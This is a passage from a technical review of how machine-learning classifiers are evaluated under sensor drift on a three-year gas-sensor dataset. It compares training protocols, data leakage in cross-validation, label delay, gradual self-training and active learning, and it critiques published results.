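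The batch 10 results are harder to explain. For 16 of the same 18 methods, batch 1 was a better source than batch 9, even though batch 1 was almost three years old. SVM-gfk scored 41.78% with batch 1 as its source and 15.76% with batch 9, slightly below the 16.7% expected from guessing.

All 16 results compare the same two training batches on the same test batch, so they are not independent evidence. One of the two exceptions is also doubtful. JDA with an RBF kernel rises from 34.0% to 37.9%, but BDA at μ = 0.5, which should be the same method, scored 55.8% on batch 10 with batch 1 as its source when different values of μ were tested. The 34.0% therefore probably comes from different settings.

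Tao and colleagues (2019) and Jiang and colleagues both attribute the low accuracy on batch 10 to contamination during the five months without power. Contamination can explain why a classifier trained on batch 9 does badly, but not why one trained on batch 1 does better, because both were trained on data from before the interruption.

The interruption may have partly reversed the earlier drift. Suppose the readings in the one-sensor example have fallen by eight units by batch 9. Ethanol is then at 0 to 4 and ammonia at 10 to 14, and a new classifier has its cutoff at 7. If the interruption raises all readings by nine units, ethanol moves to 9 to 13 and ammonia to 19 to 23. The original cutoff of 15 still separates the two gases, but every reading is now above the newer cutoff, so the newer classifier labels everything ammonia and scores 50%. In the real data any reversal must have been partial,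 since the old classifiers also make many mistakes on batch 10.

With batch 9 as its source, ML-rbf scores 12.4% on batch 10, which is below chance (16.7%) by much more than sampling error. This fits the idea that readings moved into places where other gases used to be. If the contamination had only blurred the gases together, accuracy should have stayed near chance. It is still unclear whether the readings moved back towards their positions in batch 1, and Jiang and colleagues describe the contamination as usually irreversible.

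Alternatively, batch 9 may be a poor training set. It is slightly larger than batch 1, with 470 measurements to 445, and its gas mix is more even, with 55 to 101 measurements of each gas compared with 30 to 98. But it combines data from months 24 and 30, and it may cover a less suitable range of concentrations. Training on each of batches 2 to 8 and testing on batch 10 would help to decide between the two explanations. If accuracy fell steadily as the training batch became newer, a partial reversal would be more likely. If only batch 9 did badly, that batch would probably be at fault.

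The corrupted lines in the original file for batch 10 are not the main cause of the 26-point difference between SVM-gfk's two scores. Liu and colleagues published in March 2014, so they may well have used the faulty version, but the errors affected only 3.3% of the batch, and both protocols used the same test data.

### Fifty labels from the target batch

With 50 labelled target examples, DAELM-T averages 91.86% accuracy under fixed source training and 91.82% under rolling retraining. The two accuracies are within 1.1 points of each other on every batch. With these labels, it makes little difference whether the source is the oldest batch or the latest one.

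Zhang and Zhang take the results as proof that their methods are robust to drift. A simpler reading is that the methods learn most of what they need from the target batch. In DAELM-S, 20 labelled target examples carry as much weight as 20,000 source examples, and batch 1 has only 445. The comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on the 50 target examples alone, which would show how much the source batch adds.

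The baseline, ELM-rbf, improved little as Zhang and Zhang raised the number of labelled target examples from 5 to 50. They conclude that it cannot adapt, but it weights every example equally, so even 50 new examples make up only 10% of a training set that includes batch 1, and 1.4% of one that includes batch 7. Giving the new examples more weight, as DAELM-S essentially does, might have helped the baseline too.

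For DAELM-T, Zhang and Zhang list a weight of 0.001 for fitting the target labels and 100 for matching the base classifier. With those values, the base classifier would dominate, and its age should matter a great deal. The results look as if the reverse were true, so the two values may have been swapped in print.

The test accuracies also seem to include the labelled target examples. On batch 4, DAELM-T with 50 labels scores 99.32%, averaged over ten runs. That matches 1,599 correct answers out of 1,610, the total for ten runs on all 161 measurements. Without the labelled examples, the total would be 1,110, and no whole number of correct answers out of 1,110 gives 99.32%. Other scores on small batches also fit the full batch size. Including the labelled examples would raise the average by only about 0.3 points, even if the classifier got all of them right.

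Even with 50 labels, DAELM-T scores only 59.5% and 59.9% on batch 10 under the two protocols, compared with 100% on batch 9 under both. The source hardly affects these scores, so the age of the training data is unlikely to be the main reason for the low accuracy on batch 10. Fifty labels across six gases is about eight per gas, which may be too few for 3,600 measurements at different concentrations. Batch 7, which is equally large, has the next-lowest accuracy, at 83.1%.

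### Weighted and unweighted averages

All the averages so far give each batch equal weight. Weighting the batches by size instead gives the share of all measurements that the method classified correctly. The table compares the two kinds of average, with the weighted ones calculated from Zhang and Zhang's per-batch accuracies.

| Method | Fixed, equal weights | Rolling, equal weights | Fixed, by size | Rolling, by size |
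|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM-rbf | 38.9% | 68.0% | 38.3% | 59.0% |
| SVM-gfk | 63.8% | 68.6% | 58.9% | 59.1% |
| ML-rbf | 53.6% | 48.2% | 53.2% | 45.6% |
| ML-comgfk | 67.3% | 79.6% | 67.9% | 74.0% |
| DAELM-T, 50 labels | 91.9% | 91.8% | 83.3% | 83.4% |

When batches are weighted by size, the support vector machine's gain from rolling retraining falls from 29 points to 21, and SVM-gfk's almost disappears. The main reason is that batch 10, the only batch on which rolling retraining makes the support vector machine less accurate, rises from 11% to 27% of the average. SVM-rbf and ML-rbf still change rank order between the protocols. DAELM-T's two averages remain close to each other, but both fall by more than 8 points because its weakest results are on the two largest batches.

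Weighting the batches equally ignores that accuracies on the large batches are more precise, while weighting them by size makes the average depend on how many measurements the laboratory happened to take in each period. The UCI Machine Learning Repository describes the goal as good performance, or as little degradation as possible, over time, which might suggest weighting by time instead. If each batch is weighted by the number of months it includes, the support vector machine averages 45.7% under fixed source training and 69.4% under rolling retraining, a gap of 24 points.

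The weighting can also change which of two methods looks better. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Attention-Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation Framework for Drift Compensation*, compare 12 methods on batches 3 to 10 and weight their averages by batch size. In their table, domain regularised component analysis (DRCA), which looks for features that the source and target batches share, averages 68.4%. Local discriminant subspace projection (LDSP), an extension of DRCA that also uses the source labels to separate the gases, averages 70.0%. With equal weights, DRCA would be ahead, 76.2% to 74.8%.

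Their table also includes the accuracies of DAELM-S with 20 labels, copied from Zhang and Zhang's results for fixed source training. The average over these eight batches is 80.0% with equal weights but 74.3% in the newer table, which weights the batches unequally. A reader who compared the two averages without noticing the weights could think that the method had failed to replicate, even though the accuracies for each batch are identical.

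The training data also differ. The column headings list batches 1 and 2 as the sources for every method, but the copied DAELM-S results come from training on batch 1 and 20 labelled target examples. The new model trained on both batches, so its lead of about 9 points over DAELM-S partly reflects a second labelled batch, although it had no target labels.

### Repeated results and the best gas

The accuracies for SVM-rbf and SVM-comgfk are the same to two decimal places in Zhang and Zhang's tables and in both papers by Tao and colleagues. They evidently come from one set of experiments, so the three papers are not independent replications of the 29-point gap. Jiang and colleagues' nearest-neighbour results are a more useful check, because they come from a different classifier and still show a gain from rolling retraining, though a smaller one.

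In any such pair of tables, the accuracies on batch 2 should match apart from any randomness in training, so a reader can compare them to check for consistency. In Jiang and colleagues' tables, the RBF version of BDA has an accuracy of 81.11% in one and 82.72% in the other, with the same μ. This difference is too small to affect their main conclusions, but it is larger than some gaps between competing methods.

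In *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, Dong, Li and Yajima (2026) test a network of artificial neurons that communicate in brief pulses and keep adapting without labels. When comparing methods on the gas data, they report only the result for each method's best-performing gas. They say this follows the procedure of Vergara and colleagues and makes the comparison fair.

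A classifier's accuracy on its best gas is a poor guide to its accuracy on the other five, even when every method follows the same rule. A classifier that correctly identifies 95% of ethanol samples and half the samples of every other gas would score 95% by this rule, but its balanced accuracy would be 57.5%. One that always predicts ethanol would score 100% but classify only 16.7% of batch 10 correctly. Results for the best gas therefore can't be compared with the averages under either protocol.

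Two recent re-evaluations, *Sensor Drift Compensation in Electronic-Nose-Based Gas Recognition Using Knowledge Distillation* (2025) and *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks*, keep fixed source training but replace rolling retraining on the previous batch with cumulative training. The first also criticises earlier work on these data for weak statistical validation.

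## Training on all earlier batches, and random cross-validation

Two other designs are easy to confuse with fixed source training and rolling retraining. In *cumulative training*, the researcher trains a new classifier for each batch t on all earlier batches and tests it on batch t. This resembles rolling retraining, except that the researcher never discards old data. On the gas data, the training set grows from 445 measurements for the test on batch 2 to 10,310 for the test on batch 10. In *random cross-validation*, the researcher pools and shuffles the measurements from all batches before running, say, ten-fold cross-validation, so the training and test data come from the same months.

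### The case for keeping old data

In *Sensor Drift Compensation in Electronic-Nose-Based Gas Recognition Using Knowledge Distillation*, Lin and Zhan object that rolling retraining is unrealistic because people who maintain a classifier normally train it on all the data they have. Holzinger and Colletti give a similar reason for using cumulative training sets. The objection is strongest where labels are expensive, since an operator who has paid for 3,613 labelled measurements in batch 7 has little reason to discard them when the 294 from batch 8 arrive.

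Some operators, however, cannot keep old data. A small device may lack the memory to store old readings, and a hospital may be allowed to keep patient records for only a limited time. Rolling retraining represents their situation fairly, although they might still be able to keep old classifiers after deleting the data.

Old examples can also reduce accuracy. In the earlier example of two classes that move together, suppose the batches are equal in size and the training data is unlimited. A cumulative classifier then puts its threshold at the average of all past centres, which falls further behind the current centre with every batch. It scores 79.8% on batch 10, compared with 61.3% for fixed source training and 92.7% for rolling retraining. Over all nine test batches it averages 87.3%, also between the other two.

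On the gas data, old examples seem to help more than they hurt. Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift*, removed toluene and, for each batch from 3 to 10, trained a small neural network on all earlier batches. Its accuracy averaged 86.9%. The support vector machine in Zhang and Zhang's tables, trained only on the previous batch, does about as well on batches 3, 4, 7 and 8, where the previous batch is large. It averages 88% on these, and the network averages 85%. On batches 5, 6, 9 and 10, where the previous batch has fewer than 500 measurements, the support vector machine averages 46% and the network 89%.

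These are different classifiers, and some of the gap on batch 6 arises because batch 5 has no toluene. Batch 5 gives a cleaner comparison, because neither it nor batch 4 contains toluene. On batch 5, the support vector machine scores 56.3% and the cumulative network 97.4%. Old data therefore seem to matter most when the latest batch is small, as the theory of window length predicts.

Lin and Zhan expect cumulative training to be the harder test for methods that correct drift, because the pooled batches differ from one another. They did not run rolling retraining, so their experiments do not test this expectation.

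### Drift correction under two designs

Lin and Zhan ran both fixed source training and cumulative training, with the same neural network and the same methods for adapting it. One method is DRCA, the shared-feature method described earlier. Another is *knowledge distillation*, in which a "teacher" network first learns from the labelled source data and then gives every source and target measurement a probability for each gas. A "student" network learns to reproduce those probabilities, so it trains on target measurements without their true labels.

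Lin and Zhan randomly split each target batch in half 30 times, each time using one half to choose settings and the other for testing. They then checked whether each method differed significantly from the plain network in accuracy, precision, recall and F1. With nine target batches and four scores, this gives 36 comparisons for each method under each design.

| Method | Training data | Significant gains | No significant difference | Significant losses |
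|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCA | Batch 1 | 1 | 20 | 15 |
| DRCA | All earlier batches | 10 | 17 | 9 |
| Distillation | Batch 1 | 15 | 20 | 1 |
| Distillation | All earlier batches | 9 | 24 | 3 |
| Both combined | Batch 1 | 1 | 20 | 15 |
| Both combined | All earlier batches | 11 | 18 | 7 |

DRCA did harm under fixed source training but helped about as often as it hurt under cumulative training. A researcher might well keep DRCA after running only cumulative training, but would reject it after running only fixed source training. Both designs train on batch 1 for the test on batch 2, so the difference must come from the later batches. Lin and Zhan suggest that DRCA can remove differences between gases along with the drift. That risk may be smaller when the source includes several batches with different gas mixes, but the experiment did not test this.

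The counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. The four scores for a batch usually rise and fall together, so the 36 comparisons are closer to nine independent ones. The 30 splits also reuse the same measurements, so a significant difference means that the result is repeatable on this target batch, but it is weak evidence about another sensor array.

As a reference for performance without drift, Lin and Zhan also trained and tested the network within each batch. Its accuracy averaged 0.979, with a standard deviation of 0.035 across the ten batches. This average includes batch 10, for which the repository lists no within-batch accuracy. Some of the batch accuracies must be imprecise, since each test used 15% of a batch. For batch 4 that is about 24 measurements, so a single error lowers accuracy by about four percentage points.

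The results for the adapted networks depend on tuning on target labels. Lin and Zhan tried nine values of the distillation temperature, which controls how evenly the teacher spreads its probabilities, and 14 combinations of settings for DRCA. For each target batch, they kept the settings that gave the highest accuracy on the labelled half. They kept the other half separate, so the network could not score well by memorising the answers. But an operator following this procedure would need labels for 1,800 measurements from batch 10 before using either method. With that many labels, it would be simpler to train a new classifier on batch 10.

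The plain network has none of these settings, so tuning them can only favour the adapted methods. DRCA's 15 losses are therefore stronger evidence than distillation's 15 gains. A more realistic procedure would choose the settings on a batch that is already labelled and keep them for later batches.

### Behind a 50-point gap

*Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks*, by Kim, Shin and colleagues, reports a much larger difference between the same two designs. The team tested a neural network small enough for portable detectors. Without adaptation to the target batch, it averaged 38.66% over batches 2 to 10 when trained on batch 1, and 89.0% when trained on all earlier batches. Both designs train only on batch 1 before testing on batch 2, so their results there should agree if the tests otherwise match. In that case, the gap over the other eight batches averages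 nearly 57 points.

Each figure is plausible on its own. The support vector machine in Zhang and Zhang's tables also averages 39% under fixed source training, and Warner and colleagues got a result similar to the 89.0% with cumulative training. The two cumulative networks' results on batch 10 are also fairly close, at 77% and 73.7%.

The 50 points still don't isolate the effect of the extra batches, because Kim and colleagues did not treat the two designs identically. They ran five partitions of the data for fixed source training and 30 for cumulative training. The partitions are chronological in both cases, but Kim and colleagues call the protocol revised or corrected only when they discuss the fixed-source results. Their adaptation method had no significant advantage over DRCA in those results when both had the same labels, yet they describe a large advantage under cumulative training as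 consistent with the fixed-source findings. The cumulative results may therefore date from before the correction. This might matter little for the unadapted network, since it trains on no target data and the partition mainly affects which measurements are in the test set.

The published spreads, 14.5 points for fixed source training and 1.2 for cumulative training, are not comparable either. The 14.5 probably describes variation between batches, whereas the 1.2 presumably describes variation between partitions. The cumulative network's accuracy must vary between batches by much more than 1.2 points, because it drops to 77% on batch 10, 12 points below its average.

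Even the "uncompensated" network receives some drift correction, because Kim and colleagues subtract each sensor's median reading within every batch. This removes a uniform shift in the readings but introduces an error when the gas mix changes. In the one-sensor example, the median in month 1 is about 15 if the two gases are equally common, so ammonia runs from 3 to 7 after the subtraction. If nine samples in ten are ammonia, the median is 19.8 and ammonia runs from −1.8 to 2.2. A cutoff at 0 then labels 44% of the ammonia as ethanol, although the sensor has not changed. A cumulative network is trained on several gas mixes rather than the single mix in batch 1, so part of the 50 points may come from the changing mix.

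Differences in label use also make the adaptation methods harder to compare. Under cumulative training, Kim and colleagues' version of distillation averaged 97.3% and DRCA 90.9%, but distillation used labels for 20% of the measurements in the target batch, while DRCA used none. When they gave DRCA the same labels under fixed source training, it averaged 49.5%, compared with 47.9% for distillation. Without target labels, distillation averaged 37.5%, slightly below the network with no adaptation. Much of distillation's 6.4-point lead under cumulative training may therefore be due to the labels.

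### Random cross-validation

Unlike cumulative training, random cross-validation does not keep the test data later than the training data, and this has a large effect on the scores. Schaller and colleagues compared ten-fold cross-validation on the gas data with a split by time, in which they trained on batches 1 to 5 and tested on batches 6 to 10. The table gives the F1 scores. "Ensemble" is the method of Vergara and colleagues, and AutoML-DC is Schaller and colleagues' own system, which searches automatically for a good combination of classifiers.

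| Classifier | Random cross-validation | Trained on batches 1–5, tested on 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Support vector machine | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Ensemble | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| AutoML-DC | 0.99 | 0.76 |

The high scores come from *leakage*, meaning that the training data contain information that would not be available in real use. Measurements from the same period share the same sensor state, and when the classifier labels a measurement from batch 10, it has already trained on about 3,240 others from that batch. Schaller and colleagues describe the problem partly as the same examples appearing in both the training and test sets, but proper cross-validation prevents that.

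In the one-sensor example, ethanol readings over the first eight months range from 1 to 12 and ammonia readings from 11 to 22. A single cutoff between 11 and 12 classifies 98.4% of them correctly, so random cross-validation gives an accuracy of about 98%. But the classifier trained in month 1 has an accuracy of only 50% in month 8.

Cross-validation measures how well a classifier can label measurements from a period for which it already has labelled examples. A laboratory needs to know this if it wants to fill in missing labels in an archive. The high scores also help to explain why cumulative training works well on these data. If old ethanol readings often coincided with new ammonia readings, no classifier that uses only the readings could score 0.98 on all ten batches at once. Old and new examples evidently seldom conflict, so keeping the old ones does little harm. It does not follow that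 the early batches alone are enough to classify the later ones.

Leakage explains only part of the drop in scores. Cross-validation trains on about 12,500 measurements, while the split by time trains on 3,633. Toluene accounts for 79 of those 3,633 (about 2%) but 17% of the later measurements. Schaller and colleagues' detailed results for this split list only five gases, however, so they may have dropped toluene.

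The ensemble's 0.29 is also weak evidence of how well it performs in its intended use. Vergara and colleagues designed it to add a classifier and adjust its weights after every batch, but in the split by time it gets no new training data after batch 5. When Warner and colleagues updated it at each step, it averaged 76.4% accuracy on five gases.

One of Schaller and colleagues' later results seems to have the same leakage. They report an F1 score of 96% for AutoML-DC after training on the first half of the data. The table for this result covers 727 test measurements, almost exactly a fifth of the 3,633 in batches 1 to 5, and the counts for each class roughly fit a random fifth of those batches. So the 96% probably comes from a random sample of the training period, and isn't comparable with the 76% on batches 6 to 10.

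A milder leak can occur before training, when a researcher rescales each feature by its average over all ten batches. The training data then contain information from later batches. Seiter and colleagues avoid this by calculating the scale from the source batches alone and applying it unchanged to the later ones.

### When the recording date gives away the class

Leakage is worse when each class comes from a different period. *Drift in a popular metal oxide sensor dataset reveals limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) found this in another well-known gas dataset, of 18,000 recordings of ten gases made in a wind tunnel over 16 months. The recording times in the file names show that the laboratory recorded the gases in separate blocks, often weeks apart. The sensors drifted between blocks, so their readings in clean air were often enough to identify the block, and therefore the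 gas.

Dennler and colleagues trained a support vector machine on a random 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest. Each recording starts 20 seconds before the gas release. The classifier identified the gas correctly 94.3% of the time from only the first tenth of a second, even though the tunnel contained no gas yet.

Subtracting each sensor's initial reading, a standard correction, only partly solved the problem. Accuracy then started at chance but was clearly above chance after five seconds, well before the release. The sensors evidently also drifted during recordings, in ways that differed from block to block.

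To reduce the effect of drift, Dennler and colleagues then kept only three gases recorded close together in time, left out the sensor that drifted most, and used a less affected position in the tunnel. When they subtracted the initial reading, accuracy stayed close to the chance level of 33% until the gas was released, then rose to slightly above 60%. This probably reflects real gas recognition better than the near-perfect accuracy on the full data, though the sensors at that position may also have received less gas. They found 18 publications that had used the dataset to test classifiers without taking precautions against drift.

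The three-year dataset is much less vulnerable to this leak, because its makers presented the gases in random order. According to the documented counts, always guessing the most common gas in each batch would be right 24.7% of the time, compared with 21.6% for always guessing the most common gas overall. The high cross-validation scores on these data must therefore come mostly from real differences between the gases, which the classifier has learned under the same sensor conditions as in the test.

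For future datasets, Dennler and colleagues recommend measuring gases in random order. If that isn't possible, they recommend measuring the same gases in several batches at different times and taking training and test data from separate batches. Splitting the wind-tunnel data by time alone would not fix the problem, because many gases in the later months would be missing from the earlier ones.

### Selecting from the past

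Cumulative training weights all old examples equally, while rolling retraining gives zero weight to everything before the last batch. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) presents a weighting method that includes both extremes, as well as weights between them that fall exponentially with age. But age is a crude guide to an example's relevance if old conditions can return.

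Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Varying Propensity Score to Bridge the Gap Between the Past and Present*, weight each old example by how typical it is of the present. For an example x from time t, the weight at the current time T is

ω(x, T, t) = p_T(x) / p_t(x),

where p_t is the distribution of the data at time t. An example twice as likely now as when it was recorded counts double. To estimate these weights without knowing the distributions, Fakoor and colleagues train a model to tell each example's true recording time from false ones.

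They compared this weighted method with cumulative training on all past data and with training on the latest step alone, always testing one step ahead. In one experiment, the inputs followed a normal distribution whose mean moved slowly back and forth, and an example's class depended on whether it was above or below the current mean. Training on the latest step was close to ideal, while cumulative training did much worse. In another experiment, the data were small photographs from CIFAR-10, and only the proportions of the classes changed. Cumulative training then beat training on the latest step, because an old photograph of a cat is still a good example of a cat. The weighted method did well in both experiments.

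When the relation between inputs and classes changes, the weights have to take the label into account. Suppose the mean moves from 0 to 1, and an input of 0.8 that used to belong to the upper class now belongs to the lower one. If the weight depends only on the input, an old example at 0.8 gets a weight of 1.35, because that input is more typical of the new data than of the old, even though the example's label is now wrong. If the weight also depends on the label, it is zero. The method also assumes that the next step will resemble the current one, so it could not have predicted a jump like the one before batch 10 of the gas data.

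Warner and colleagues use the earlier batches differently, to summarize how the sensors have changed. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, goes through these batches in order and takes one labelled example of each gas from each batch. The main network then combines the resulting summary with the measurement to be classified. In principle, this lets it learn the direction of the drift.

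The summary modestly raised average accuracy over batches 3 to 10, from 86.9% with plain cumulative training to 88.2%. It helped most on batch 9, where accuracy rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. It also helped on batches 7 and 10 but slightly lowered accuracy on batch 6. A longer history may make the summary more useful, although eight test batches are too few to be sure. The method needs an example of every gas from every earlier batch, which is one reason Warner and colleagues left out toluene.

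An operator can also choose how much past data to train on by checking which amount worked best in the most recent evaluation. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tests this rule on language models, comparing models trained on all web text up to a given year with models trained on only the last five years of it. In 97% of cases, the model that did better in the most recent yearly evaluation also did better the following year. The rule would probably be less reliable on the gas data, where the previous batch may have 3,613 measurements at one step and 294 at the next.

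## Which labels each protocol assumes

On the gas data, fixed source training uses only the 445 labels in batch 1. Rolling retraining uses all 10,310 labels in batches 1 to 9, about 23 times as many. Cumulative training needs the same 10,310 labels but keeps training on the old ones. A researcher also needs labels for batches 2 to 10 to score the classifiers, but an operator can run a classifier without scoring it.

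Rolling retraining also requires the labels for each batch before the next one begins. Batch 7 covers month 21 and batch 8 begins in month 22, so an operator would have to label all 3,613 measurements of batch 7 almost at once. The San Diego laboratory knew each label before the measurement began because it chose the gas. The owner of a gas detector in a factory doesn't know what is in the air, so they would have to send samples to a laboratory or expose the sensors to reference gases to get labels.

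In Zhang and Zhang's tables, rolling retraining raises the support vector machine's accuracy by 29 points to 68.0%, but it requires 9,865 extra labels. Their own method, DAELM-S, averaged 80.8% using batch 1 and 20 labels from each target batch, or 625 labels in all. The two methods differ in other ways, but a few labels from the current batch seem to help more than thousands from the previous one.

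### When labels arrive late

*Label delay* is the time between a prediction and the arrival of the true label. A bank, for example, may learn that a card payment was fraudulent only when the customer disputes it weeks later. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes immediate, delayed and infinite latency. Fixed source training treats every label after batch 1 as infinitely late. Rolling retraining allows some delay within a batch, as long as all labels for batch t−1 arrive before batch t begins. Test-then-train evaluation is stricter because each label has to arrive before the next example.

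If labels arrive d batches late, the newest classifier available for batch t comes from batch t−1−d. The rolling score is then the average of R[t−2,t] for a delay of one batch, or R[t−3,t] for a delay of two. In the earlier example of two classes that move together, rolling accuracy would fall from 92.7% with no delay to 90.9% with a delay of one batch and 88.1% with a delay of two. With ten batches, the number of scores also falls, from nine to eight and then seven. At a delay of eight batches, only R[1,10] is left, which is the last score under fixed source training.

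On the gas data, a delay would also make the missing toluene affect more test batches. Without a delay, batch 6 is the only test batch with a gas that its training batch lacks. With a delay of one batch, the classifier for batch 7 is trained on batch 5, which has no toluene, so its accuracy can be at most 84.3%. A delay of two batches affects batch 8 as well.

A labeling delay measured in calendar time would affect the steps unevenly. If labels took three months, the test on batch 10 would not change, because batch 9 ended six months before batch 10 began. But the labels for batch 6 would still be incomplete when batch 7 began, so the operator would have to use batch 5 instead.

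*When Does Oversampling Help?* (Awad and Sengar, 2026) measured the effect of label delay on six synthetic streams of 100,000 examples, in which the labelling rule changed halfway through. The change was spread over 10,000 examples in three streams and was instant in the other three. Labels arrived 2,500, 10,000 or 20,000 examples late. With few exceptions, the first predictions became less accurate as the delay grew.

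Awad and Sengar divide the delay by the length of the drift, but their evidence that this ratio matters is weak. The same delays gave ratios thousands of times higher in the streams with an instant change than in the other streams, yet the two kinds of stream showed no clear difference.

Part of the loss may be unrelated to drift. With a delay of 20,000, a classifier has no labels for the first fifth of the stream, whereas rolling retraining has no such warm-up period. Suppose the delayed classifier predicts the common class throughout that period, and afterwards recognises 95% of the common class and 60% of the rare one. The geometric mean of the two recognition rates, which is Awad and Sengar's main measure, is then 0.68 instead of 0.75, even if the data never change.

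Awad and Sengar also tested *continuous re-evaluation*, in which the classifier revises its predictions for examples whose true labels have not yet arrived. The updated classifier predicted all of these examples again after every 100 new labels. At the longest delay, this raised the geometric mean by 0.10 to 0.14 for the methods that rebalance the classes, although some of that gain probably came from replacing the predictions of untrained classifiers. On real data, revision helped where the data drifted but made little difference where they were stable.

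A revised prediction is useful only if the user can still act on it, as when an airline updates an estimated arrival time during a flight. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) points out that asking for several predictions of the same case is often impractical in fraud detection and online credit scoring, so the first one counts. The first prediction also counts for a gas alarm, so its owner should look at the delayed rolling score and ignore any later revisions.

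Some labels never arrive, and the classifier's own decisions may determine which ones. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives the example of a bank that learns whether applicants repay only if it accepts them. Suppose a classifier accepts 800 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 760 repay, and rejects 200, of whom 100 would have repaid. The bank observes 95% accuracy on the accepted applicants, but accuracy on all applicants is 86%. Under rolling retraining, the missing labels would also distort the next classifier, which would learn only from accepted applicants.

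To correct for delayed labels, Prati and de Faria split each unlabelled example among the classes in proportion to the classifier's estimated probabilities until its label arrives. The resulting performance estimates are good only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. In their experiments, the correction recovered recall in some real settings but only partly corrected precision and specificity. Drift can worsen the calibration, so the estimates may be least reliable when conditions are changing fastest.

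### Self-training through unlabelled batches

An operator who has labels only for batch 1 can still collect unlabelled readings from later batches. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analyse a way to use them, called *gradual self-training*:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled source batch.
2. Use it to predict labels for the next batch. These predictions are *pseudo-labels*.
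3. Train a new classifier on that batch with its pseudo-labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later batch in order.

In the one-sensor example, the first cutoff, 15, classifies every reading in month 2 correctly. Ethanol readings in that month range from 7 to 11 and ammonia readings from 17 to 21, so the new classifier's cutoff is 14. By month 8 the cutoff is 8 and accuracy is still 100%. The months in between are necessary because the original classifier labels everything in month 8 as ethanol.

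Fitting the pseudo-labels in step 3 is not enough to change the classifier. In month 2, for example, the old cutoff of 15 already fits its own pseudo-labels perfectly. Kumar and colleagues therefore use regularisation, which in this example favours the cutoff with the widest margin on both sides. They also turn each prediction into a definite label, because a classifier trained on the old one's probabilities could match them exactly by staying the same.

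They tested the method on two image sets. The first was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which they rotated by up to 60 degrees. The labelled source images were rotated by 0 to 5 degrees and the target images by 55 to 60. The second was the set of yearbook portraits that Holzinger and Colletti also used. It had 2,000 labelled portraits from 1905 to 1935, 14,000 unlabelled ones from the following decades, and a target set from 1969 to 1973.

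| Training data | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled source only | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Source, then unlabelled target images | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Source, then all unlabelled images pooled | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Source, then unlabelled images in order | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The order of the images made a 50-point difference to accuracy on the digits, with no additional labels. The gain on the portraits was much smaller. Accuracy on portraits from the source years was about 98%, so if the later portraits are equally easy to classify, gradual self-training recovered a little over a third of the lost accuracy. Regularisation was essential for the digits. In a separate run, accuracy was 83.8% with it and 45.8% without it.

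Mistakes can compound, because each classifier learns from the errors of the one before. Kumar and colleagues prove a limit on this for linear classifiers. It requires that some linear classifier separates most of each batch with a margin, that the inputs of each class move by less than that margin between batches, and that the class proportions stay constant. If α₀ is the loss on the source batch, the loss after T steps is at most

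β^(T+1) × (α₀ + sampling error), with β = 2 / (1 − shift/margin).

Even for a tiny shift, β is at least 2, so the bound roughly doubles with every step. After nine steps, the multiplier is at least 1,024, and the bound is useless unless the initial loss is below 0.1%. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss does grow exponentially, doubling every two steps. The method can follow small shifts without accumulating error under stronger assumptions, namely that each class is normally distributed with equal spread in every direction, the first classifier is nearly ideal, and unlabelled data are unlimited.

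Similar composition between neighbouring batches is also not enough for gradual self-training to work. In another test, Kumar and colleagues replaced the slow rotation with a changing mixture. Each batch had slightly fewer upright digits and slightly more turned by 55 to 60 degrees, with none at angles in between. Gradual self-training then reached only 33.5%, about the same as going straight to the target.

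Kumar and colleagues mention ageing sensors as a motivation, but the gas data do not meet their conditions. The proportions of the gases change from batch to batch, and batches 3 to 5 contain no toluene, so before batch 6 the classifier would train on three batches in a row without a real example of it. The change across the power cut before batch 10 may also be too large for one step. In the one-sensor example, if the readings fell by eight units in one month, the old classifier would label everything ethanol, and later rounds of self-training could not recover the distinction between gases.

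Recent work tries to limit the build-up of errors. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) proposes labelling a few examples at a time and updating the classifier after each group, instead of labelling a whole batch at once. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) models the shift as a continuous path and reports accuracies of 97.0% on rotated digits and 87.6% on portraits. Both are higher than Kumar and colleagues' results, though the experiments may differ in other ways. The flow matching method's accuracy on the digits fell most when the intermediate images were missing.

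*Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) describes how to generate artificial intermediate batches when few real ones exist, but artificial batches for the five months without power would be guesses.

Repeated self-training can also lose information when the data distribution stays the same. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) studies this in ridge regression, which predicts a number and shrinks its coefficients to reduce noise. With plenty of data and uncorrelated features, each round multiplies a feature's coefficient by s/(s + λ), where s is the feature's variance and λ is the strength of the shrinkage. With λ = 0.1, a feature with a variance of 1 keeps 42% of its coefficient after nine rounds, but one with a variance of 0.1 keeps only 0.2%. This removes noise from the low-variance features, along with any useful signal they contained.

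### Buying a few labels

*Active learning* is a compromise in which the learner chooses a few examples from each new batch and an expert labels them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) developed one such method, AL-DC, in *Active Learning on Dynamic Clustering for Drift Compensation in an Electronic Nose* and tested it on the gas data under both settings. AL-DC sorts the target batch into six clusters, one for each gas, starting from the average reading of each gas in the training data. It then picks the most informative measurement from each cluster in turn and retrains the classifier with the new labels.

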